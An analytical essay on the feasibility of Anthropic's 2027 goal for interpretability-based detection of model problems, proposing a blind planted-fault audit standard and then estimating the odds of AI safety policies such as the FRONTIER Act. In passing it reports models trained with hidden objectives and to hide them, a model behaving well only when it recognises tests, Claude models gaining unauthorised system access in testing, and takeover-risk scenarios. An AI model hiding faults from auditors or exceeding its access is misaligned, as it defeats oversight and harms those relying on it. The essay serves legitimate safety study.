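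"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. If it means before the year begins, Anthropic had less than four weeks left in early December 2026. Its public safety roadmap lists dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for interpretability. Anthropic retired the roadmap's only alignment goal on 19 October, but says that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include evidence from interpretability. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December, says that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand models fully. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

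Using interpretability tools in every assessment is progress, but it doesn't show that the 2027 goal is close, because a company can do this without knowing how many problems the tools miss.

### Giving the words a test

Nobody can estimate the probability of reaching the goal until "reliably", "most" and "problems" have definitions. "Most" is the hardest to define, because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a commercial model. Auditors who find twelve problems can't tell whether three more remain or three hundred. "Problems" might cover only deception and power-seeking, or also include flattering the user. "Reliably" needs a limit on false alarms, since an auditor could otherwise catch every problem by reporting every possible fault in every model.

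Researchers can get around the missing list by planting faults themselves. They train a model to have a known fault, such as a secret loyalty to one country, and ask auditors who don't know the fault to find it. A testable version of the 2027 goal could use the same method:

- By 31 December 2027, an outside examiner prepares 200 models. Half have one planted fault each, with ten models for each of ten kinds of fault, and the other half have none.
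- Auditors with interpretability tools examine all 200 without knowing which are faulty. For each model, they name one fault or report that they found none.
- Detection of a kind of fault is "reliable" if they name it correctly in at least nine of its ten models. They detect "most" problems if they do this for at least six of the ten kinds.
- They raise false alarms on at most 5 of the 100 sound models.
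- Equally skilled auditors without the tools do clearly worse. Otherwise the result would say little about interpretability.

Suppose two teams each name 75 of the 100 planted faults correctly and raise 5 false alarms. Both have a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The first team finds seven or eight of the ten faults of each kind, so it detects no kind reliably and fails. The second finds all ten faults of seven kinds but only five of the remaining thirty faults, so it passes, provided the tools made the difference. A company would still want to know which three kinds the second team did not detect reliably, especially if deception was one of them.

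Auditors could also meet the standard for detection by luck. If they had an 80% chance of finding each fault, whatever its kind, and their results were independent, they would meet it about 13% of the time. An examiner who thought that too high could prepare more models of each kind.

The two rates also affect how much a clean audit should reassure us. Suppose that one in five models awaiting release has a serious fault. Out of 1,000 such models, auditors with the rates above would miss 50 of the 200 faulty ones and clear 760 of the 800 sound ones. About 6% of the cleared models would therefore be faulty (50 out of 810), compared with 20% before the audit. But if natural faults were harder to find than planted ones, and the auditors caught only a quarter of them, about 16% of the cleared models would be faulty (150 out of 910), and the audit would hardly be worth having.

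### What auditors have found

In a blind audit in 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Amodei's essay describes an exercise of this kind in which some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it does not establish a 75% detection rate, because all four teams examined the same model and the exercise covered only one fault. People also cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

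Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger, repeatable test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, using four training methods per behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

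The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which generated a wide variety of prompts and collected the model's responses, raised this to 58.0%, but it was not an interpretability tool. Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. They lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on the models trained most effectively not to confess.

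One of these tools pushes a model's internal state towards honesty. The agent succeeded only 22.3% of the time with it, partly because models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Results also varied between faults. In ordinary conversation, the agent detected an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. If "reliably" means nine times out of ten, only the first fault would count as reliably detected.

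These results are discouraging for the 2027 goal, but not conclusive. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the same tools better. On the other hand, ten guesses is generous. Every model in the set also had a planted fault, so the test cannot measure a false alarm rate.

A newer tool has done better. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in English, and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the descriptions alone (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, May 2026). Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation means. A description therefore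 counts as good if the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. In the finished versions, the second copy recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model from the 2025 audit. These agents found the root cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the data that had produced the fault, which earlier tools had needed. But the tool's descriptions can contain false details. For example, it might describe a text about a historical dynasty as mentioning a particular king when it doesn't.

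Anthropic has also used interpretability on its own models before release, without planting a problem to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to training examples with translated questions but untranslated answers. The problem was already obvious from the model's answers, so the tool helped to explain it, not to detect it.

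Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence of detection, because interpretability exposed a problem in a leading commercial model that ordinary testing had missed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's usual tests unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers identified a pattern in its activations that accompanied this recognition, and when they subtracted the pattern, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. However, this only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so nobody knows how far 8% is from the true rate.

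### Doubts about reliability

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They were disappointed by how little that research had achieved, both their own and other people's. Most existing methods struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, such as long chains of reasoning by large models acting in complicated environments. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

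Their experience with sparse autoencoders shows why they changed course. These programs split a model's activations into separate features that people can label, such as the concept of hesitating. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the activations. When the team later tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, they often did no better than simpler methods. For example, the researchers had predicted that detectors built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but this was mostly false.

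The team now judges its methods by tasks with a checkable answer, such as finding a planted goal. A reply to the DeepMind post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that this favours methods that beat a simple baseline over methods that produce understanding. That is a fair worry about basic science, but a target for detecting problems needs some measure of detection, which a researcher's sense of improved understanding doesn't provide.

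Researchers can give up on complete understanding and still pursue the 2027 goal. Doctors detect many diseases they cannot fully explain, and the researchers who tested Sonnet 4.5 only partly understood what was happening inside it. Nanda and colleagues make the same point and still recommend work on model internals. Their pessimism about reverse engineering counts against the goal only if detecting most problems requires reverse engineering, which nobody has shown.

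A more serious doubt is whether success with planted faults carries over to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures interpretability tools by how much they help an investigator, calls this unclear. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults are easier to find, because the training that plants them changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret. A fault that arises during ordinary training may be more spread out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the only known answer in such audits is the one researchers planted, and that a model on sale has no planted answer. Auditors therefore can't confirm that a tool works on the models they need it for.

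Researchers can answer part of this objection with indirect checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether a model believed it was being tested, but they could predict when it was more likely to believe this. Their tool flagged the belief more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the tool detects something real, but the researchers still cannot calculate its detection rate because they cannot count the cases it missed.

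Lindsey gives a reason to continue interpretability work whatever its chance of success. Other ways of catching problems rely on reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This change makes success in interpretability more valuable and may attract more researchers, but it doesn't make the problem easier. Based on the published evidence, auditors would probably fail the 200-model test today.

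### A result, a procedure or a condition

The 2027 goal is for a research result. Companies and governments could instead require specific tests, or forbid the release of a model until auditors approve it. Each of the three options raises a different doubt about feasibility.

| Target | Technically possible? | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success if tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors pass the 200-model test by the end of 2027 | Unknown until somebody does it | Near certain for the research | Doubtful, because it depends on discoveries |
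| A developer runs the test before each release and publishes both rates | Yes, with today's tools | Fairly high for a voluntary promise, lower for a law | High, because it needs only staff, time and money |
| A developer releases no model until auditors pass the test | Yes, because a developer can always hold a model back | Low while auditors are likely to fail | Depends on whether the developer keeps its word under pressure |

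Research goals can be precise. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal to build an automated system that would find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the deadline, 1 January 2027, and the company's "moderate confidence" of meeting it. Anthropic compared the system with the outsiders' best efforts in 24 cases, of which the system won 23 and tied one. The company declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the test and judged the result itself, but the test did produce a result. The 2027 interpretability goal has no comparison of this kind.

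Anthropic also set itself a procedure under which, by 1 October 2026, it would include interpretability findings in its assessments of new models and check its methods on intentionally misaligned models. It did not say how many such models it would use or what share of the faults it had to find. It included the findings, but admits that it carried out the exercises with misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It could have run more exercises without any new discovery, so the shortfall reflects its priorities. A stated minimum would have made the shortfall easier to see.

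A condition on release can succeed even if the research fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 30% chance that auditors can pass the test by the time a model is ready. If they can't, there is a 50% chance that the company holds the model back as promised. The chance that the company keeps to the condition is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. But in more than half of those cases (0.35 out of 0.65), it would do so by not releasing the model. The condition would then work much like a pause on that company's releases, so it would meet much of the same resistance.

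Companies that accept a condition also have a reason to prefer an easy test. Allowing ten guesses per model instead of one would make auditors far more likely to pass, but would leave the public no safer. An outside examiner should therefore set the test and keep the planted faults secret from the developer. Outside review has so far been weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but reviewers who see only the developer's account cannot measure what its auditors missed.

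The choice of target also affects how much risk is reduced, because finding a fault does not fix it. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security practices* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards, so a duty to test and publish would have changed nothing. A condition on release would have forced a decision about whether the faults were acceptable, although it might not have prevented these incidents, which happened during testing.

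In 2025, Amodei opposed making companies run interpretability tests because it was "not even clear" what a law should require. That objection is weaker now. A law could require large developers to let an outside examiner run a blind audit before each major release, with some fault-free models included, and to publish the detection rate for each kind of fault and the false alarm rate. If a regulator later wanted to make release conditional on the results, it could use several years of these figures to set the pass mark.

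## Estimating the chance of success

A legislature considering whether to require an AI safety measure, such as blind audits, needs some idea of how likely the measure is to work. Forecasters have three main ways to estimate this. They can look up how often similar attempts succeeded, multiply the chances of all the decisions the measure depends on, or ask people to forecast or bet on what would happen if somebody tried it.

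### Records of similar attempts

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

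The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple did worst, with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. But 53% is not the chance that a company will keep its next promise, because the average depends heavily on which companies and promises we count as similar:

| Comparison class | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
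| The 6 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | 74% |
| The 10 other companies | 41% |
| The 7 companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| The 8 companies that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| All 16 companies, on protecting model weights only | 17% |

Suppose we want to predict whether companies will keep to the White House Accord of September 2026. Five of its six signatories (all but xAI) are among the 16, and their average score is 71%, which seems a better starting point than 53%. However, the scores vary about as much between promises as between companies, and none of the eight commitments closely resembles the accord's requirement for an outside auditor.

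A score is also different from the share of promises kept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on protecting weights, but no company met all three, so the success rate was zero if keeping the promise means meeting all of them. The 92% average for labelling AI-generated audio and images is inflated because companies that make no such content passed automatically. The average among the eight that do make it was 84%.

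The study's biggest weakness is that it scores what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well and have good reason to keep the details secret, so 17% may be too low. But companies may also have met some indicators for reasons unrelated to their promises. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it.

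In recent two-year Congresses, about 2% of the bills introduced became law. AI bills seem to have done even worse. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, counts over 150 of them in the Congress of 2023–2024, none of which became law. If each had independently had a 2% chance of becoming law, the chance that all would fail would have been about 5% (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists one law enacted in the next Congress as of December 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

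These rates are a poor guide to the chances of a bill with serious support. Members introduce many bills to make a point and do nothing to get them passed, which hardly counts as trying in the conditional account's sense. A bill with sponsors from both parties and supporters on the relevant committees surely has a better chance than 2%. But the more closely we match the comparison class to the bill, the fewer cases it contains. The closest class has very few attempts and no successes, since Congress has never created a regulator for the most capable AI models.

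Forecasters can best handle this problem by starting with a broad class, adjusting its rate for stated reasons, and reporting the estimates that other reasonable classes would have given. They should also choose the classes before looking up the rates, because they could easily find a class that supports almost any conclusion.

Counting only separate AI bills also misses measures that pass as part of larger bills. For example, Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the annual defence bill for 2026 contained rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

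### Seventy clearances

When there are few similar cases, a forecaster can break a measure into the decisions it needs. The best-known attempt is *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984), a book first published in 1973 about the difficulty of making federal programs work.

The book is about a project in Oakland, California. A federal agency, the Economic Development Administration, agreed to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal in the hope that the companies using them would hire minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) describes how Congress had provided the money, local people seemed to be in favour, and there was little conflict. Several years later, almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of approvals the project needed from different people, which they counted as about 70.

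If each clearance has the same chance p and they are all independent, the chance of getting all 70 is p^70:

| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.00000016, or 1.6 in ten million |

This result is hard to believe, because plenty of federal programmes do work. The political scientist Elinor Bowen explained in 1982 that the calculation ignores officials' ability to ask again after a refusal. With three independent tries at each clearance, an 80% chance of getting it rises to 1 − 0.2^3 = 99.2%, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to 0.992^70, or about 57%.

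Clearances also affect each other. Once several agencies have approved a project, the others may not want to be the ones who stop it. If this raises the chance of each clearance from 80% to 99% after the first ten, the project has a 6% chance of getting all 70. Supporters can also group the clearances. If they seek the 70 in seven meetings of ten, and each meeting has an 80% chance of approving all ten, the project has a 21% chance. Bowen also suggested cutting parts of a policy so that it needs fewer clearances.

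Persistence helps much less if some refusals are final. Suppose there is a 5% chance, for each clearance, that the official in charge will refuse however often anyone asks. Then even with unlimited tries, the chance of getting each clearance is at most 95%, and the chance that the whole project succeeds is at most 3%. This seems a realistic worry for AI policy, where some legislators oppose regulation on principle.

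Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reviewed both the original model and Bowen's changes, found no empirical basis for the probabilities, and concluded that the model fits only one special kind of implementation. The lack of an empirical basis is a serious problem when there are 70 steps, because raising the guess for each step from 95% to 99% makes the estimated chance of success 18 times as high. With ten steps, the same change makes it only about one and a half times as high. It is therefore better to use a few broad steps and to estimate each one assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

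### From a committee to a working regulator

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting), a bill on the most capable AI models, is a good test of this method. It grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes the opposition the draft soon met from industry, civil society and labour groups.

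On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier AI as a separate bill with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill proposed audits and transparency reports.

Senators were working on a different text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state laws. But in September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing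 role in AI safety framework*, 2026). So senators are interested, but there is more than one text to reconcile with the House bill.

As of 4 December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was not law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, described Trahan's revised version that month. The revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in place. If it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse. Supporters will therefore probably have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control after the midterm elections.

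The table below estimates the chance that a bill introduced in January 2027 leads to a working regulator by the end of 2029. A working regulator has enough staff to examine every leading new model and enough power to act on what it finds. The numbers are illustrative guesses, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
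|---|---|---|
| A House committee approves the bill | 80% | 80% |
| The House passes it | 85% | 68% |
| A Senate committee approves it | 70% | 48% |
| The Senate passes it, which usually takes 60 of 100 votes | 50% | 24% |
| The two chambers agree on one text | 85% | 20% |
| The president signs it | 50% | 10% |
| Congress funds the regulator | 85% | 9% |
| The regulator writes its rules and hires evaluators | 70% | 6% |
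| Courts leave its main powers in place | 85% | 5% |

The guess about the president has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Trump has preferred voluntary agreements, so a forecaster asked today might put the chance that he would sign a frontier AI bill at 20%. But a bill that had reached his desk would probably have won over some Republicans, perhaps after talks with the White House. Using 20% instead of 50% would count the same opposition twice and lower the chance of a law from 10% to 4%.

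On these guesses, a law would have only about a 51% chance of producing a working regulator. Raising that to 75% would help as much as raising the chance of a law from 10% to 15%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains one way a law could fall short. It discusses a related framework that would require testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and warns that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. The framework also assumes a new industry of private assessors. The institute thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

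Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act disagree. In a press release on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, calls for a competitive market of independent verifiers because technology moves faster than law. That might work better in the long run, but it adds steps. Companies would have to enter the market, and the government would have to decide which of them to trust.

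Supporters could avoid many of the steps by attaching the bill to a larger one. In *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, Zeckhauser (1981) studied ten pieces of environmental legislation and discussed coupling with other bills as a way to spread benefits and costs. In a recent example, Trump signed a package on 3 December 2026 meant to speed up permits for pipelines and power plants, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). Four senators, two from each party, had drafted the package as an amendment to replace the whole text of an unrelated House tax bill (U.S. Senate, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026).

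The annual defence bill is the obvious way to pass AI rules because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. If party leaders had a 15% chance of agreeing to include the FRONTIER Act, its chance of becoming law this way would be almost 15%, compared with 10% as a separate bill. But opponents could still demand its removal, and leaders might agree to a weaker version than a committee would have written.

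Trahan's revision is an example of Bowen's advice to cut parts of a policy. Leaving out binding standards should reduce opposition from companies, though it may also reduce the bill's effect on risk. The effect of leaving stronger state laws in place is harder to judge. People who want to protect those laws have one less reason to oppose the bill, but companies that hoped for a single national rule have less reason to support it.

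### More than one route

A plan that needs every step to succeed is fragile even if each step is likely to succeed. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises Google's April 2025 safety plan for this, while calling it the best from any leading AI company. The essay lists eight conditions the plan depends on. For example, AI must improve without large jumps, evaluators must be able to recognise dangerous abilities, and Google must spend enough of its computing power on alignment research. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being met, the plan would have a 43% chance of working.

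Alternatives raise the chance of success. If any one of three independent measures would be enough and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5^3, or about 88%. Google's plan includes some alternatives, with measures to prevent a model from acquiring harmful goals and others to limit the damage if it acquires them anyway. The essay recommends building in alternatives at every level of a plan, especially at the top.

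The same reasoning applies to outside testing of AI models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a federal law will bring it about, a 30% chance that state laws will, and a 20% chance that an agreement between companies will. If these routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. But they are unlikely to be independent, since a change in public opinion or a large lobbying campaign would affect all of them. In the worst case, the federal law and the agreement would succeed only where state laws also succeeded, and the chance would be 30%.

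Routes can also block each other. A federal law that overrode state laws, as the June draft and the Senate draft would have done, might replace strong testing rules in one state with weak rules everywhere. Someone adding up the chances of alternative routes should therefore check that success on one would leave the others open, or at least make them unnecessary.

### Attempts made when conditions are good

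Forecasters can also skip the chain and directly estimate the chance that a measure succeeds if somebody tries it. But governments mostly try measures when conditions are favourable, such as when voters are worried and the economy is strong. Observed attempts therefore succeed more often than attempts at other times would.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 1,000 governments consider the same safety law, 200 under good conditions and 800 under bad. Under good conditions, half try to pass and enforce the law, and 60% of those succeed. Under bad conditions, only 5% try, and 10% of those succeed.

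| Conditions | Governments | Attempts | Successes | Successes if all of them tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 200 | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Bad | 800 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 64 | 200 |

In the record, 64 of 140 attempts succeeded, or about 46%. But if every government tried regardless of conditions, 200 in 1,000 would succeed, or 20%. A government that tried today in bad conditions would have a 10% chance.

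The right figure is 46% if we know only that a government has made an attempt, because the attempt itself is evidence that conditions were good. We can also multiply 46% by the 14% chance of an attempt to get the right chance of implementation, 6.4%.

The past success rate is the wrong figure for someone who wants to cause more attempts. If a campaign persuaded another 40 governments to try while conditions were bad, the campaigners would expect about 18 more successes based on the record, but they would get 4. Doubling the chance of an attempt doubles the chance of implementation only if the extra attempts are as likely to succeed as the usual ones.

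The best remedy is to record the conditions along with the results. If we know which attempts took place in good conditions, we can calculate the 60% and the 10% separately and use the figure that fits the present. This is harder in practice because nobody measures some conditions well, such as how determined a minister is. Selection also affects the records of company promises. Companies choose which commitments to sign and probably prefer those they already expect to keep, so their record is likely to be better than it would be for promises that a government had pressed on them.

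### Betting on a decision

Some people hope markets can produce better conditional forecasts. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.30 suggests a 30% chance. A conditional market refunds all bets if a specified condition is not met. For example, traders could bet in one market on whether AI will cause a major cyberattack in 2028 if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, and in another on whether it will if Congress does not. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government that would use such markets to choose policies.

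In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that these prices do not measure what a decision would cause. In the cyberattack example, Congress might be most likely to pass the law if AI had already become very dangerous. Traders would then expect more attacks if the law passed than if it didn't, even if they thought the law would prevent some. In Dynomight's notation, the market estimates P(A | B), but a decision-maker needs P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if somebody brings B about. In the example of the 1,000 governments, P(A | B) is 46% and P(A | do(B)) is 20%.

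The objection goes back at least to *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015). The post gives an example in which whether Kim Jong-un stays in power affects both who wins an American election and whether North Korea launches a nuclear attack. A market would then link the winner to the attack even if the winner had no influence on it.

Dynomight argues that the problem would remain even if the market made the decision and officials' hidden reasons no longer mattered. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way up, and there is a 59% chance that this is heads. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other.

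On present evidence, coin A is slightly more likely to land heads. But a trader should pay more for a contract on coin B, because other traders may find out which way it lands. If coin B always lands tails, the contract's price will fall and the trader will get a refund. If it always lands heads, the price will rise and the trader will win. Dynomight also proves that, when a low market price cancels the bets, no payout rule can make traders always bid what they believe.

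Hanson replied in the comments that prices will settle on whichever version of the conditional probability wins the most bets, and that decision-makers should want to use that version. Another commenter accepted part of the criticism but defended markets as a way to choose between options. The trader's trick works only while a refund is likely. A contract on a bad cancer treatment, such as cutting off the patient's left leg, might be a cheap gamble while nobody expects doctors to choose it, but once it looked likely to be chosen, traders who thought it would fail would sell. So unpopular options may be overpriced even though the top-priced option is still the best. Dynomight answered that nobody had stated the assumptions under which this would always work.

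Even if the commenter is right, the defence is of limited use for estimating feasibility. The commenter concedes that the market can get the number itself wrong. That may not matter to someone who only needs to know which of two bills is better, but it matters to someone who wants the chance that a bill would succeed if tried. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* adds that ordinary prediction markets do not affect the events they predict. Their good record is therefore weak evidence about markets that make decisions.

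Dynomight would still like to see more conditional markets, though people should treat their prices like any other correlations. In 2013, Hanson himself warned that prices can be badly distorted when decision-makers know things that traders do not. If a market on a safety law opened shortly before the vote, traders would already know about recent accidents, the economy and most legislators' positions. The vote would then reveal less about conditions, so the price would be closer to the law's real chance of success.

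The most reliable fix is to make some decisions by lot and refund the bets on all the others. Chance then decides whether an attempt takes place, so an attempt is not evidence about conditions. But if only one decision in 20 is made by lot, traders get their money back 19 times out of 20 and have little reason to research carefully unless the stakes are very large. Legislatures are also unlikely to pass laws by lottery, but a regulator could use one on a smaller scale. If it had only enough evaluators to audit half of the AI companies in its first year, it could choose them at random and compare the two halves afterwards.

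## Ranking proposals by their chance of being carried out

A government or donor that can back only a few safety measures has to rank them, and the ranking depends on whether it judges them by their chance of success if tried, their chance of implementation or their effect. Most published rankings cover only some of these.

### Ratings from 76 experts

In August 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures available to developers of large models would reduce four kinds of risk (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024). They invited 303 people who worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 76 completed the survey.

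| Measure | Agreed that it would reduce risk (range across the four risks) | Did not call it "not feasible" |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and security threats | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% | 98% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | 99% |
| Risk limits, set by a third party, that halt development when crossed | 51–78% | 97% |

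Experts could answer "not feasible" if they thought that "the scientific or technical understanding of the intervention is not mature enough" to carry it out robustly. Like Ansari's readiness ratings, this answer concerns technical possibility. Experts chose it most often for identity checks on customers (9% of experts), removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model (8%) and giving regulators a structured argument that a model is safe (7%). Uuk and colleagues conclude that at least 91% thought every measure technically feasible. This slightly overstates the result, because someone who left the box unticked may have been unsure.

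The survey doesn't show whether anyone would adopt the measures, because participants had to assume that the law required each one, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This sets both the chance of an attempt and the chance of success if tried to 1, so the agreement figures rank the measures by effect alone. Whistleblower protection and mandatory halts are only two percentage points apart on feasibility, but a legislature is surely much more likely to pass the first.

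The ranking also depends on who answers. People in industry, who know most about carrying out such measures, made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied. In a pilot survey, 15 people at a conference in California rated 37 measures, and their top five included putting a significant fraction of staff on safety work. The main survey combined staff and computing power in one measure, much as Hubinger's proposal to reserve compute for safety does, and that measure did not make the final list of eight priorities.

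### Plans ordered by political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks whole strategies by how much political will they need. The more will there is, the more time developers have for safety work before they hand control of research to AI. Charbel Raphael, a critic of the framework, set out the probability of each scenario beside the risk that AI systems would then take control from people:

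| Greenblatt's plan | Who acts, and how much time it buys | Chance of the scenario | Takeover risk in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperate internationally, for about 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures 1–3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of 2–9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company works with limited compute | 45% | 45% |
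| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 15% | 75% |

Multiplying each scenario's chance by its risk and adding the results gives an overall takeover risk of about 38%. More than half of that comes from Plan D.

Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, and the arithmetic supports this. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan D would lower the overall risk by 0.30 points, and moving it from D to C would lower it by 0.25. Moving it from C to B would lower the risk by only 0.07, and from B to A by only 0.06. A campaign for international cooperation would therefore achieve little if it only turned a determined American effort into an international one. To lower the risk much, it would have to bring about cooperation in cases where Plan D or E would otherwise have happened.

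These results assume that the risk estimates are right. Charbel Raphael doubts the 13% for Plan B, because the United States cannot spend one to three years on safety if China uses that time to catch up. Greenblatt replied that the United States might sabotage Chinese AI companies. Charbel Raphael then asked Anthropic's model Claude for a better estimate and got about 27%. A language model's guess is weak evidence, but if Plan B carried a 27% risk and Plan C still carried 20%, more political will would make the world less safe. Charbel Raphael thinks the same problem also raises the risk of Plan C, which would make Plan B the safer of the two again.

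### AI 2040's Plan A

Greenblatt also co-wrote, with five others, a much more detailed plan that reuses some of the same letters. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Daniel Kokotajlo runs, published the plan, AI 2040: Plan A, in July 2026. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", but also "plausible enough to aim for".

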